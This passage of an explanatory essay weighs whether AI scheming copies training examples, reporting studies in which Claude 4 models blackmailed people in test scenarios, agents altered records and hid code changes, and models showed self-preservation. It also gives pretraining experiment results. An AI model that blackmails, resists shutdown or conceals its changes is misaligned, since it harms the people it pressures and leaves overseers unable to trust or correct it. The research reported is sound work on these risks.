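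These incidents show that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but we can't infer from them how common it is, because people post the most striking cases and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place. The rise may partly reflect growing use of agents. The category "related to scheming" also includes open disobedience, which isn't scheming because nothing is hidden. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

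None of this settles why models behave as they do. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak but consistent evidence of self-preservation in the two studies it covers. It concludes that we can't yet tell whether the models have a strategy of self-preservation or the scenarios trigger simpler patterns of behavior.

### If the behaviour copies examples

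One of those simpler patterns is imitation. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of scheming, sets aside whether models are "role-playing" in general, but thinks it matters whether they are directly imitating AI behaviour of this kind. If a model is copying particular stories, the behaviour should weaken when those stories are missing from its training, whereas a model pursuing a goal should show the behaviour again in new forms wherever it serves that goal.

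*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the pretraining data of four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful or deceptive. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

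| What the model read | Questions whose situations appeared in the invented documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it answers such questions, though the effect of good examples is much clearer than the effect of bad ones. A model with no overall preference would choose the bad action about half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the extra bad examples made no difference on questions without matching documents. After all four copies had gone through the same later training for safety and helpfulness, the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs still did best, but the copy that had read about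 badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied agents at Anthropic in scenarios including one where Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. They concluded that the blackmail was largely due to gaps in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

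They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target scenarios like the test. Tracing the blackmail to training was useful because it helped the developers see what to change. The original 65% rate was still just as worrying, since a threat copied from fiction can hurt its target as much as one the model devised.

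In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI faced dilemmas like those in the test and behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But a low rate can mislead if the training resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. As with a leaked answer, the model had learned what to do in the test without learning to behave well in general.

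If the behaviour copies examples, the estimate of what the model can do should not change. The estimate of what it tends to do becomes less certain in situations unlike the examples, and could rise or fall. A contrived scenario may exaggerate the risk in ordinary office work, but a real crisis might resemble the examples closely enough to produce the same behaviour. Anthropic has since tested agents more broadly in simulations of realistic work, and found them altering records and hiding changes to code. Tests like these can show whether the behaviour extends beyond dramatic blackmail plots.

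The table sets out how each finding should change an estimate, and what to test next.

| Finding | Effect on the estimate of present capability | Effect on forecasts | Next test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was stored | Lower for new tasks (from 70% to 60% in the example); unchanged for the stored answer itself | Lower for tasks unlike those in the training data | Write new tasks, and check how easily a user could find the stored answer elsewhere |
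| Known skills were recombined | Unchanged | Lower where a needed skill is missing; higher where the model has every skill but doesn't yet join them | Test each skill alone, then supply the first steps of a solution and see whether the model can finish |
| The behaviour copies examples | Unchanged, though the estimate of the model's *tendency* becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations | Depends on what future models read and on which situations their safety training covers | Change the examples in training, then test the model in situations that resemble neither the examples nor the safety training |
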